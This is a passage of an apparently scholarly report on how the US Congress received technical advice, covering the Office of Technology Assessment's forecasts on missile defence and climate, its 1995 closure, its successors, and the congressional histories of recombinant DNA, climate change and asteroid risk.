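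Only substantive use involves a change of belief, and from outside it looks much like the other two. A member who voted to restrict lie detectors may have learned from OTA that they were unreliable, or may have opposed them for years and welcomed the support. Strategic use resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which information helps allies do more of what they already wanted.

Most congressional staff surveyed said OTA's reports were useful, though nobody knows how many read them. Bimber, quoted by Keiper, concluded that OTA "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way". He thought it mainly helped committees frame issues and set an agenda. OTA's influence is also hard to measure because it sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill, and those bills look the same as others that failed.

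### How the forecasts turned out

OTA's finding on lie detectors has held up. In 2003 a National Academies committee also found them too inaccurate for screening employees. This was an easy test, however, because OTA was judging an existing device from existing experiments. Missile defence and climate change are much closer to long-range technology risks, because OTA had to assess things that had mostly not happened yet.

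#### Missile defence

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) was OTA's first paper on Reagan's missile defense plan. Ashton Carter, a physicist who became Secretary of Defense three decades later, wrote it alone under contract, with full access to classified studies. He asked whether lasers and similar weapons in space could protect American society almost completely, meaning that Soviet warheads totaling no more than about 100 megatons would get through. He judged the prospect "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

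Carter argued mainly from the contest between attacker and defender, and much less from the state of laser technology. If ten warheads are heading for ten missile silos, one to each, a defender who wants to save just one silo, no matter which, can choose it at the last moment and needs one perfect interceptor. A defender of ten cities must save them all, and the attacker can send all ten warheads to any one of them. If interceptors can protect only the city where they are based, each city needs ten, or a hundred in all. If the attacker adds ten warheads, the silo defender needs one more interceptor and the city defender needs a hundred more.

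Interceptors in space would not be limited to defending one city, but Carter pointed out the Soviet Union could counter them more cheaply too. It could build missiles whose engines burned out sooner, attack the satellites, or use decoys. Most of these needed only existing technology, whereas the defence did not yet exist. Carter also warned against comparing the project with the atomic bomb or the moon landings, because an enemy, unlike nature, changes its behaviour to defeat an engineer.

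The administration had commissioned its own experts, led by James Fletcher, who were more hopeful. Their *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* set out a long-term research plan that they considered technically feasible. This did not directly contradict Carter, because a research plan can be feasible even if the weapon it aims to produce is not. Many people in Washington still treated the two documents as conflicting answers to the same question.

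The 1988 report was more specific. On very optimistic assumptions, the Pentagon might be able to deploy a first system between 1995 and 2000, and it might stop "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of Soviet warheads. OTA also saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. It set the threshold for catastrophe at a 90% loss of performance, which it admitted was arbitrary. Beside this finding, OTA printed a reply from the programme's officials, who said that the software was manageable and that the military had relied on other systems without full testing.

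OTA also explained the best argument for a missile defence that lets some warheads through. In its example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defender has 1,000 perfect interceptors. Assigned at random, they would stop each warhead half the time and save about 312 targets. If the defender instead covers the targets facing one warhead first, then as many as possible of those facing three, 666 survive. OTA accepted the arithmetic, but noted that this strategy requires the system to distinguish warheads from decoys, which nobody had shown it could do.

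So far the engineering judgments look good. The United States deployed no interceptors in space in the 1990s or the two decades after. Its present system is meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and whether it could do so is disputed. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that an American Physical Society study found current defences inadequate against a handful of North Korean missiles and better ones unlikely for at least 15 years. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed. The American Institute of Physics lists studies from 1987, 2004 and 2012 that found similar problems with the size and cost of space-based defences and with countermeasures against them.

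The outcome is weaker confirmation than it seems, because nobody tried to build the full system and see whether it failed. The expert studies are also not fully independent of one another. In 1984 Carter thanked four people, including Garwin, who were later members of the 1988 panel.

OTA was much less prepared for a change in politics. The 1988 report assumes that systems that might arrive between 2005 and 2015 would still face the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. That assumption was reasonable, since Congress had asked about an enemy with comparable technology, but it shows how a careful technical forecast can depend on a political premise that nobody was asked to examine.

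Lawmakers' positions moved little. The 1988 report gave Democrats arguments for cutting SDI, and Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called OTA's work on the programme "pernicious and distorted". Congress was already giving SDI much less than its backers thought necessary well before the report, so OTA at most strengthened that restraint.

A Los Angeles Times editorial on the report, *Catastrophic Failure*, replaced OTA's careful wording with a stronger claim. OTA had described the chance of catastrophic software failure as "large enough to take seriously", but the editorial called it "a very good chance". A member of Congress who read only the editorial would have come away with a stronger belief than OTA's evidence supported.

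The idea of missile defence in space returned in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a system, later named Golden Dome, that would include space-based interceptors. That July, Congress approved roughly $25 billion towards it. According to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*, Trump promised a working system before the end of his term for $175 billion. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily get round it, much as Carter had argued about the Soviet Union. Rockets and satellites have become far cheaper since 1984. That is a fair reason to reconsider the idea, but cheaper launches also help the attacker's countermeasures.

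#### Climate change

Three Senate committees and two House committees asked OTA whether the United States could slow climate change. The LTER Network, a group of ecological research sites, announced that the report was due in summer 1990. OTA published it, as *Changing by degrees*, in 1991.

According to OTA, carbon dioxide and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and sprays accounted for 80% of the warming that human activity had committed the planet to over the previous decade. Governments had already agreed to phase out CFCs, so OTA concentrated on carbon dioxide. It correctly expected this to be a harder problem because industrial economies depended so heavily on fossil fuels. Countries have since almost eliminated CFCs, while world emissions of carbon dioxide are far higher than they were in 1991.

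Two years later, in *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate* (1993), OTA turned to living with the consequences of climate change. It told Congress that most analyses expected the Earth to warm by several degrees over the next century, even with international efforts to prevent it. The planet has since warmed by 0.2°C or more per decade, a pace that would exceed two degrees in a century. Warming so far has been consistent with the forecast, though two-thirds of the forecast period is still to come.

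OTA based its climate forecast on what most scientists already thought. Good advice of this kind led to little legislation. Congress set no limit on national carbon dioxide emissions in the years that followed, and members' positions later divided by party. A member may have believed the entire 1991 report and still voted against a fuel tax because voters at home opposed it.

These cases don't show how accurate OTA was overall, because they are only a few of its 750 publications, and people tend to remember and reprint the reports that lasted. Keiper found that many others had gone stale or had been forgettable from the start. Still, the cases suggest that a patient, well-advised staff can give lawmakers sound judgments about technology decades ahead, especially when the question depends on physical limits or a well-developed science, though neither condition applies very well to advanced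 AI.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA accounted for about 1% of Congress's own budget, so closing it saved little, but abolishing an entire agency showed that they were serious. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA, called its service "invaluable" but argued that it duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that auditors were not scientists and that the research service was busy answering members' daily questions. Keiper finds no other body whose work overlapped much with OTA's.

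Critics also complained, with reason, that OTA was slow. A typical report took 18 to 24 months. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, later said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made the decision. Former staff answered that OTA worked on slow problems, which one of them, Julie Gorte, called "termites in the basement" as opposed to the "wolf at the door". Two years is quick for a warning about the climate of 2050 but too long for a member facing a vote in March, and the committee chairs who decided what to request had bills to pass.

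Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, thought members should talk to scientists directly. This works for members who know which scientists to call, but a member who calls one friendly expert gets one opinion and can't easily tell whether other scientists share it.

The most damaging charge was political bias. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) accused OTA staff of caring more about discrediting SDI than about balanced analysis, and of revealing sensitive information. Warner acknowledged that OTA's general quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies. Critics at the SDI office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also disputed the technical accuracy of Carter's paper. Gibbons had three analysts review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described these reviewers as unsympathetic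 to missile defence, so the review did not settle the matter for those who made the charge.

Some of the criticism was fair. Carter wrote the background paper alone, without the usual panel of people from all sides, and it appeared while the administration was trying to win support. It also gave most prominence to a near-perfect shield, which the programme's managers said they had never promised. But Reagan's words had encouraged the public to expect one, and Carter treated less ambitious defences as an open question.

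The record of the missile forecasts is evidence against the charge that OTA distorted its technical findings, but an agency can also be biased in its choice of what to study. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so every House committee chair who requested a study in that period was a Democrat. Even an impartial staff would have spent much of its time on questions that interested Democrats. Democrats had complaints too, notably about reports on deregulation, but they had less reason to see a pattern of bias.

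Republicans seldom gave bias as their reason for closing OTA in public. Their official position was that the agency was redundant. Keiper concludes that many of them privately thought it too liberal to keep, and that memories of SDI and Kennedy still hurt it. That is plausible, but it is an inference about private beliefs.

OTA also had little support among ordinary members. It worked for committee chairs, and the large class of new Republicans barely knew it existed. Bimber's argument explains why OTA took care to please senior members of both parties, but this left it with few defenders when those members lost power. Some Republicans did try to defend it. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of the staff into the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million, and the conservative Henry Hyde supported the plan. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would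 harm the research service, and the plan failed.

### What lawmakers have used since

Members went back to asking people they trusted. In 2001 Orrin Hatch, who opposed abortion, decided to support research on embryonic stem cells after consulting two scientists he knew at the University of Utah. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican representative with a doctorate in physics, became an adviser to his colleagues, though he wanted OTA back. Before one budget hearing, a fellow Republican told Ehlers that he intended to cut the National Science Foundation because it was paying for cash machines and gambling. Ehlers explained that "ATM" also stood for a way of sending data, and that game theory was a branch of mathematics. Cue-taking worked well in this case because the member happened to talk to a colleague who knew the subject.

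The National Academies, a private body chartered by Congress, took on about fifty former OTA employees. Its committees usually have to agree on a recommendation, and former OTA director Roger Herdman told Keiper that the Academies sometimes chose members to avoid conflicting views. The resulting reports give busy lawmakers a clear answer but hide how much experts disagree, which lawmakers need to know when considering a long-range technology risk. They can also take longer than OTA's reports did.

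Britain has a smaller version, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which opened in 1989 with money from outside Parliament. Parliament later took over the funding and made the office permanent in 2001. Members of both Houses sit on its board, as members of both chambers of Congress sat on OTA's. Its standard product is a four-page briefing, and its staff and budget have always been far smaller than OTA's. An office like this costs little to run and seldom antagonizes a government, perhaps because it rarely produces anything as weighty as a 900-page critique of a project the head of government favours.

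GAO gradually took over part of OTA's job. Congress provided up to $500,000 for a trial in 2001, which led to a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at borders. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. Some of them audit federal science programmes, so not all of them do the work OTA did.

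GAO's work on AI has mostly dealt with effects that are already visible. A 2018 assessment covered AI's use in areas such as policing, finance and driverless cars, and a 2025 one covered the environmental and human effects of generative AI. Such studies help with voters' current questions about data centres, but are less help to a member deciding whether to believe a warning about superintelligence.

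Graves (2018), in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*, thought that a technology office inside another agency risked adopting its parent's habits and losing its independence. GAO has the habits of auditors, who check whether a programme has done what it should. Technology assessors have to consider what might happen, when there is usually nothing to audit. An office inside GAO does have an advantage that OTA lacked, because its parent agency is too useful for Congress to abolish.

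Reopening OTA would be legally simple, since Congress cut off its money in 1995 without repealing the law that created it. Members would only need to fund it and appoint a new board. Two Democratic representatives, Mark Takano and Bill Foster, tried to restore funding in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The votes mostly followed party lines, although several senior Republicans sided with the Democrats, including Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after inflation, but the final law left it out.

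In 2019, a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a science adviser's office to help members absorb the advice they already had. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, explained that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to revive it, which raised doubts about whether support for a new OTA would last.

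Members of Congress worried about AI in 2026 have asked for a select committee, which would give them a forum and a staff but not a standing body of technical experts answerable to both parties. A revived OTA could provide one. But if it again took 18 to 24 months to finish each study, its account of what AI systems can do would be out of date by publication. It could do better on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which safety measures could be tested and how a regulator might check them. For faster-changing questions, it would need something like the short British briefings, revised every few months.

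## How Congress's views of three earlier risks changed

Good advice helps only if members believe it and keep believing it. OTA's 1991 report on climate change has held up well, yet the two parties in Congress later took opposite positions on the subject. Scientists have also warned Congress about gene splicing and asteroids, and neither warning divided the parties. Concern about gene splicing rose and faded within about five years, while concern about asteroids has changed little in thirty years. The records on all three risks mostly show the positions members took rather than what they believed, but they also show how long a position lasted after members first accepted a warning, and sometimes why they gave it up.

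### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. On 28 June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, and after months of discussion Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt certain experiments until they knew more about the danger.

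About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the recombinant DNA experiments they had paused. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, explains that only those experiments could show them how dangerous the work was. On the last morning they agreed to resume most of it under two kinds of safeguard, sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Watson had supported the pause but came to regret it, and according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* he campaigned from 1975 against any law on recombinant DNA research. The day after the meeting, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted the Asilomar statement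 as interim rules.

Senator Edward Kennedy held a half-day hearing that April. In June 1976 NIH issued full safety guidelines, but it could enforce them only on laboratories it funded. Drug and chemical companies were starting to use the technique, and their representatives seemed hesitant to promise to follow the guidelines, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Kennedy and a Republican colleague, Jacob Javits, urged President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law did not allow this and recommended a new law.

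Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, counted 12 bills on recombinant DNA introduced in the Congress of 1977 and 1978 (*A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). A House science subcommittee held 12 days of hearings between March and September 1977. Nine Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the main House bill, *H.R. 7897* (1977). Kennedy's Senate bill was stricter and would have created an 11-member national commission that included six non-biologists (Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*). A writer in the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) saw near consensus that some federal law would pass.

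While the bills were moving through Congress, some researchers became less worried about the work. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the more cautious scientists at Asilomar, told NIH that his experiments showed no danger to people from K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. In June 1977, infectious disease experts at an NIH meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that nobody had substantiated the alleged hazards. Other scientists found that genes sometimes pass between lower and higher organisms in nature, which made the technique look less novel. The reporter Walter Sullivan thought it ironic that a law was advancing just as several of the people who had first raised the alarm decided the work could be done safely.

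Fredrickson later wrote that the biologists behind the guidelines had especially lacked advice from infection experts, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12 could be turned into an epidemic germ. So the original warning came from people who knew much more about genes than about epidemics. Lawmakers who consulted experts in 1975 might have got a calmer answer from infection specialists than from molecular biologists.

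#### Lobbying and the end of the bills

The scientists also lobbied. In September 1977, Berg sent four drafts of a letter on the subject to Daniel Nathans, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause with him (Berg 1977). In October, a signatory of that call wrote that three years of experience had lowered their own estimate of the risk and that the House bill was unnecessary. Campaigners circulated findings that helped their case as soon as they had them, sometimes in draft.

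Harvard, by contrast, wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules, and its home city of Cambridge had held hearings on whether to allow the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reports that the university hired a registered lobbyist, drafted a bill and joined other universities in a group called "Friends of DNA". When an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement, which congressional aides said contained procedural errors.

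The House commerce committee sent a bill forward in March 1978, with dissenting views attached, but Congress never passed one. On 1 June, four Democratic and two Republican senators wrote to Joseph Califano, the health secretary, saying that a law now looked unlikely and asking him to fill the gaps with his existing powers. NIH's relaxed guidelines took effect in January 1979, and Califano had regulatory agencies use their existing authority to extend them to private companies.

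#### Whether members learned or deferred

Fredrickson recalled that legislators' "ardor" for a law cooled steadily during 1977 and 1978, as new evidence about the danger arrived. The timing does not show that members learned from the evidence, since few of them could have checked the biology. They received many letters and reports that rested on the same three or four findings, and they could easily have counted each finding many times.

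Lawmakers also had some reason to discount the scientists' reassurance. In 1974 the scientists had warned against their own interest, since the pause stopped their experiments. By 1977 the same people were saying their work was safe and Congress should leave it alone. The Falmouth experts were better witnesses because they came from another field and probably had less to gain.

Burke Zimmerman, an aide to the House subcommittee handling the bill, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had agreed all along that NIH's safety rules should bind everyone. Zimmerman blamed the stalled bills on members who kept amending the administrative details. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes a deeper division between members who wanted strong penalties, members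 who trusted scientists to regulate themselves and members who preferred to leave regulation to local governments.

Zimmerman was promoting a simpler bill and had reason to play up the agreement. But the senators' letter supports him. The six still wanted the rules to cover private laboratories, which they would hardly have requested if they had come to think the research harmless. Members most likely took the scientists' word on the biology, and gave up on a law because the guidelines already covered most of the work and the remaining details were too much trouble to settle.

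The scientists' revised view has proved right. In three decades of research nobody accidentally produced a new epidemic germ, according to the National Library of Medicine. The record stayed clean even after NIH quickly loosened its containment rules in the early 1980s, which matters because a clean record under strict containment would have proved little. This answers Congress's 1977 question about accidents in ordinary laboratories, but not later questions about deliberate misuse or experiments on viruses that are already dangerous.

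A lawmaker who worried about recombinant DNA in 1976 and relaxed in 1978 was justified both times by the information then available. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He thinks the caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

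### Climate change

Scientists' warnings about the climate reached Congress in much the same way. On 23 June 1988, a very hot day in Washington, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend, not chance variation. At first, both parties supported modest steps. In 1990 Congress set up a national research programme on global change, and in 1992 the Senate approved a United Nations climate treaty with no binding limits on emissions. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed both.

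On 25 July 1997 the Senate resolved, 95–0, that the United States should not sign the next treaty, which governments were about to finish in Kyoto, if it would seriously harm the US economy or bind rich countries to cut emissions without also binding developing countries over the same period. The Kyoto treaty exempted developing countries, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it.

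The 95 senators in that vote agreed about the terms of a treaty but held different views on climate change. They included John Kerry, who wanted strong action on emissions, and others who thought the problem imaginary. Their worry about developing countries was well founded, since China's emissions passed those of the United States within about ten years.

#### The split

Some Republicans later sponsored limits on emissions. John McCain, a Republican senator, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a cap-and-trade law, under which the government fixes total emissions, issues permits for that amount, and lets companies trade them. The Senate rejected their bill by 43 votes to 55 in October 2003 and a later version by 38 to 60 in June 2005. In June 2008 a bill from Lieberman and the Virginia Republican John Warner won 48 votes, short of the 60 needed to end debate.

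Jaffe (2018) points out that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed about climate change as late as 2008. Both main presidential candidates that year, John McCain and Barack Obama, supported cap-and-trade. Newt Gingrich, who was Speaker when Congress closed OTA, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action. But most Republican senators had voted against McCain's climate bills since 2003. The leaders' agreement probably hid how few of their colleagues shared it.

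On 26 June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Only eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against it, many from districts that depended on coal or heavy industry. The Senate never voted on the bill. By 2010 McCain, who faced a primary challenge from the right, no longer supported cap-and-trade, and Gingrich later called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and Republicans cut many of them back in 2025, each time without a vote from the other party.

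Republicans' positions on climate change moved away from expert opinion as that opinion became firmer. In 1990 the United Nations' panel of climate scientists could not yet say whether people had caused the observed warming. By 2021 the panel called human influence unequivocal.

Lawmakers' public positions may exaggerate how far their beliefs moved. On 21 January 2015 the Senate voted 98–1 that climate change was real and not a hoax. The same day it split 50–49 on whether human activity contributed to it significantly, with five Republicans voting yes. A senator who thought the climate had always changed naturally could support the first statement. The votes don't show how many of the 49 doubted the second statement and how many privately accepted it but did not want to say so before an election.

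#### Why it happened

One explanation is that voters took cues from politicians. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They tracked possible causes with automated analysis of news coverage. Messages from party politicians, above all Democrats, were associated with later shifts in scepticism, including among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula think Republican voters were reacting against Democrats, and they supported this idea with an experiment in which about 3,000 people read party cues.

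The experiment shows that a cue can shift answers in a survey, at least for a few minutes. The polling evidence is harder to interpret because Democrats talked most about climate change when they were trying to pass laws that would raise energy prices. Republican voters may have been reacting to those proposals as much as to the people making them.

A second explanation gives more weight to organised opposition. In *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap traced how conservative think tanks campaigned between 1990 and 1997 to persuade people that global warming was not a problem. The think tanks worked with a small group of sceptical scientists, several of whom had links to the fossil fuel industry, and gained much better access to Congress when Republicans took control in 1995. The study's reconstruction from documents and events shows that the campaign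 existed and came before the sharpest party split, but not how members would have voted without it.

The two accounts disagree about who started the quarrel. If Democratic advocacy provoked the backlash, quieter Democrats might have kept more Republicans on their side. If the campaign of the 1990s was the main cause, keeping quiet would have left the sceptics unanswered. *Time to Wake Up* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2020) analysed the language of floor speeches from 1996 to 2015. Democrats tended to stress scientific evidence and consensus, while Republicans relied more on anecdotes and stories. The Democrats' speeches let them show that they were right, but gave Republicans little reason to change their minds.

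Voters' worries also matter. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' messages and the state of the economy affected public concern most, while scientific information had very little effect. The House voted on cap-and-trade during a deep recession, so a Republican who opposed it in 2009 may have been following voters who were worried about their jobs, regardless of what either believed about the climate.

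Deborah Guber argues in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that climate change turned from a "hard" issue, which seemed to need technical knowledge, into an "easy" one that people decide by party loyalty. That would explain why the position lasted after the recession ended. Once a stance marks someone as a loyal Republican or Democrat, new evidence about the climate doesn't bear on their reason for holding it. In a national experiment, both parties' supporters preferred a climate policy when their own party proposed it, whether it was cap-and-trade or a carbon tax that returned the money to taxpayers.

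A general conservative dislike of regulation does not fully explain Republicans' position on climate policy. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* treats Republicans as an outlier, and British Conservatives are a useful comparison. When Parliament passed a legally binding limit on emissions in 2008, fewer than ten MPs voted against it. That agreement lasted for years, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the law.

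Several of these studies are about the public, and none measured what sitting lawmakers privately believed. The change in Congress came partly from turnover, as when John Warner retired in January 2009 and a Democrat took his seat, and partly from members such as McCain changing their positions. Researchers could learn much more by following the individual Republicans who had voted for limits and asking them, after they left office, whether they had ever changed their minds about the science.

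### Asteroids

Lawmakers have agreed about the danger from asteroids for about thirty years. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the danger in March 1993. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth, and in May 1998 the House held another hearing. That year Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. An object of that size could cause worldwide damage. NASA met the goal a few years late and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

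With that search well advanced, Congress moved on to smaller objects. It required NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide within 15 years of 30 December 2005 (US Code, 2018). An object that size could devastate a region. The Republican-controlled Congress named the law after George Brown, a Democrat who had chaired the House science committee.

This revision was sensible because finding the largest asteroids had removed most of the risk of a global disaster, so smaller ones made up more of the remaining risk. Members could also rely on unusually good information. Astronomers use craters and the number of asteroids they have found to estimate how often objects of each size hit the Earth. Once they have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its position decades ahead. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032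 at about 3%. Within days it had used more observations to cut that estimate to almost nothing, and neither number caused a partisan dispute in Congress.

#### Why the money came late

The 2005 law set a goal but provided no money for the survey, which the government had still not funded five years later. Ground-based telescopes could not complete the survey alone because many of the objects are dark and faint. In *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, Mainzer (2025) told the House that NASA missed the target because it had not used sensitive enough telescopes. She leads the project to build one, a space telescope called NEO Surveyor that detects asteroids by their heat. She therefore had a clear interest in this explanation, but it matches earlier assessments. NASA officials were already pressing for such a telescope in December 2018, and Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection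 satellite* reported that even with it, NASA expected to need until at least 2034 to meet the target.

In December 2020, the month of the deadline, NASA postponed a decision on whether to continue developing the telescope (Dreier 2020, *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission*). It later planned to give the project far less than the $170 million the team had requested. The plan delayed the launch by 18 months and added $400 million to the cost, partly because cutting a budget halfway through a project is wasteful (Bloomberg Government, *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids*). By the time NASA formally approved the telescope, the estimate had risen from $500–600 million to $1.2 billion, before launch costs (SpacePolicyOnline, *Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Clears NASA Review, But Two-Year Delay Hikes Cost*).

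After 20 years NASA had found only 44% of the objects, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. At that average pace, reaching 90% would take another 21 years, and probably longer because the easiest objects to find are found first. As of late 2026, NEO Surveyor was scheduled to launch in 2027, nearly seven years after the survey should have ended, and it will then need years of observations.

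In May 2025 the House science committee held a hearing on the asteroid threat. The Republican majority's briefing paper, *From Detection to Deflection*, aimed to assess NASA's progress toward the 2005 goal, a question Democrats could just as well have raised. No faction opposes looking for asteroids, no industry loses by it, and it costs very little compared with the rest of NASA's budget, so a member can hold a sound view on it for a whole career without any colleague challenging it.

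Agreement about the risk did not make the search for asteroids a priority, though. An object at least 140 metres wide hits the Earth perhaps once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact in the 15 years that Congress allowed for the search was less than one in a thousand. Even a member who understood this would see little political benefit in defending the telescope's budget, especially as voters reward disaster relief more than preparation. In 2013 a meteor about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, and both chambers soon held hearings. NASA's spending on the search grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $40 million in 2014, but much of the growth began before Chelyabinsk, and $40 million was still far too little to pay for a space telescope.

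### The three cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Climate change | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Biologists' own call for a pause, 1974 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | Astronomers' warnings, and the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 |
| Main source of information | Biologists doing the research, later joined by experts on infection | Climate scientists, with think tanks and industry disputing them from the 1990s | NASA and astronomers |
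| Direction of revision | Down, within about three years | Democrats towards more concern, Republicans towards less | Little change, except a shift to smaller objects |
| Party split | Slight | Small at first, nearly complete after 2009 | None visible |
| Law passed | None, though NIH guidelines applied | No national cap on emissions; research programme in 1990; subsidies in 2022, cut back in 2025 | Survey goal in 2005, with no money attached |
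| Accuracy in hindsight | Good: early caution was reasonable and the lower estimate was right | Good among those who accepted the science; poor and worsening among those who rejected it | Good, though spending did not match it |

General polarisation cannot be the whole reason for the split over climate, because views on asteroids stayed the same during the years when the parties moved furthest apart. Cost is a more likely reason. A serious climate law would have raised energy prices for most voters and threatened whole industries, while the asteroid survey threatened nobody. The rules on recombinant DNA applied to only a few hundred laboratories, and lawmakers trusted the people who would have borne the cost to judge the danger.

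That last fact probably helped Congress reach a correct view on recombinant DNA, but it would have been a disaster if the biologists had been wrong. Members had no separate source of advice until NIH brought in infection specialists. Asteroids involve no such conflict of interest, since no one profits from ignoring them. On climate change, the industries with the most to lose were outside the science and could pay for a rival account of it.

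The three histories cannot separate this explanation from others, because the cases differ in many ways at once. Besides cost, climate change involved other countries, changes in people's daily lives and an old argument about the size of government. The recombinant DNA debate took place when both parties still had liberal and conservative wings, so the same debate today might divide Congress even if only the laboratories bore the cost.

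These three cases also can't show how often long-range technology risks divide the parties. One of the three did, but even if they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the true share anywhere from 1% to 91%. They are not a random sample, because they are well known for ending in striking ways, and a different set of cases would give a different picture. After Scottish researchers announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, for instance, the House passed bans on human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate didn't act on either, partly because lawmakers could not agree whether to ban cloning for medical research as well. Research on embryonic stem cells did divide the parties, but mainly over the moral status of embryos and hardly at all over how risky the science was.

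The largest gap in this evidence is the warnings that never reached Congress. In all three cases, scientists were able and willing to go to Washington, and members were willing to hold a hearing. Other scientists may have described real dangers in journals that no aide read, or telephoned offices that never called back, and Congress would have no record of it. The three cases can therefore show how lawmakers respond to a warning they have heard, but not how often they hear one in time.

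## Who testifies before Congress and what lawmakers hear

Congressional committees record who testified and publish transcripts of most hearings, so researchers can work out which warnings lawmakers had the chance to hear, and from whom, over many decades. They can seldom tell from these records whether lawmakers believed the warnings.

### Six decades of witnesses

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban and colleagues collected data on 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They sorted the witnesses by employer into 18 types, such as federal agencies, corporations and labour unions. They matched witnesses' affiliations to more than a million names from lobbying records, lists of political donors and government directories, then corrected many matches by hand. About 3% of the witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

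A quarter of the witnesses worked for federal agencies. Another 11% came from state and local governments, and 10% came from Congress, including its support agencies. Membership associations (such as veterans' groups), corporations, and think tanks and universities each accounted for 8% or 9%. Since 1960, the share from think tanks and universities has grown, while the shares from membership associations and local governments have shrunk.

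Ban and colleagues did not try to measure the witnesses' politics. Researchers usually infer an organisation's politics from its campaign donations, but many organisations never donate. A university professor and an analyst at a partisan think tank therefore count as the same type, although a committee chair choosing between them would see a large difference.

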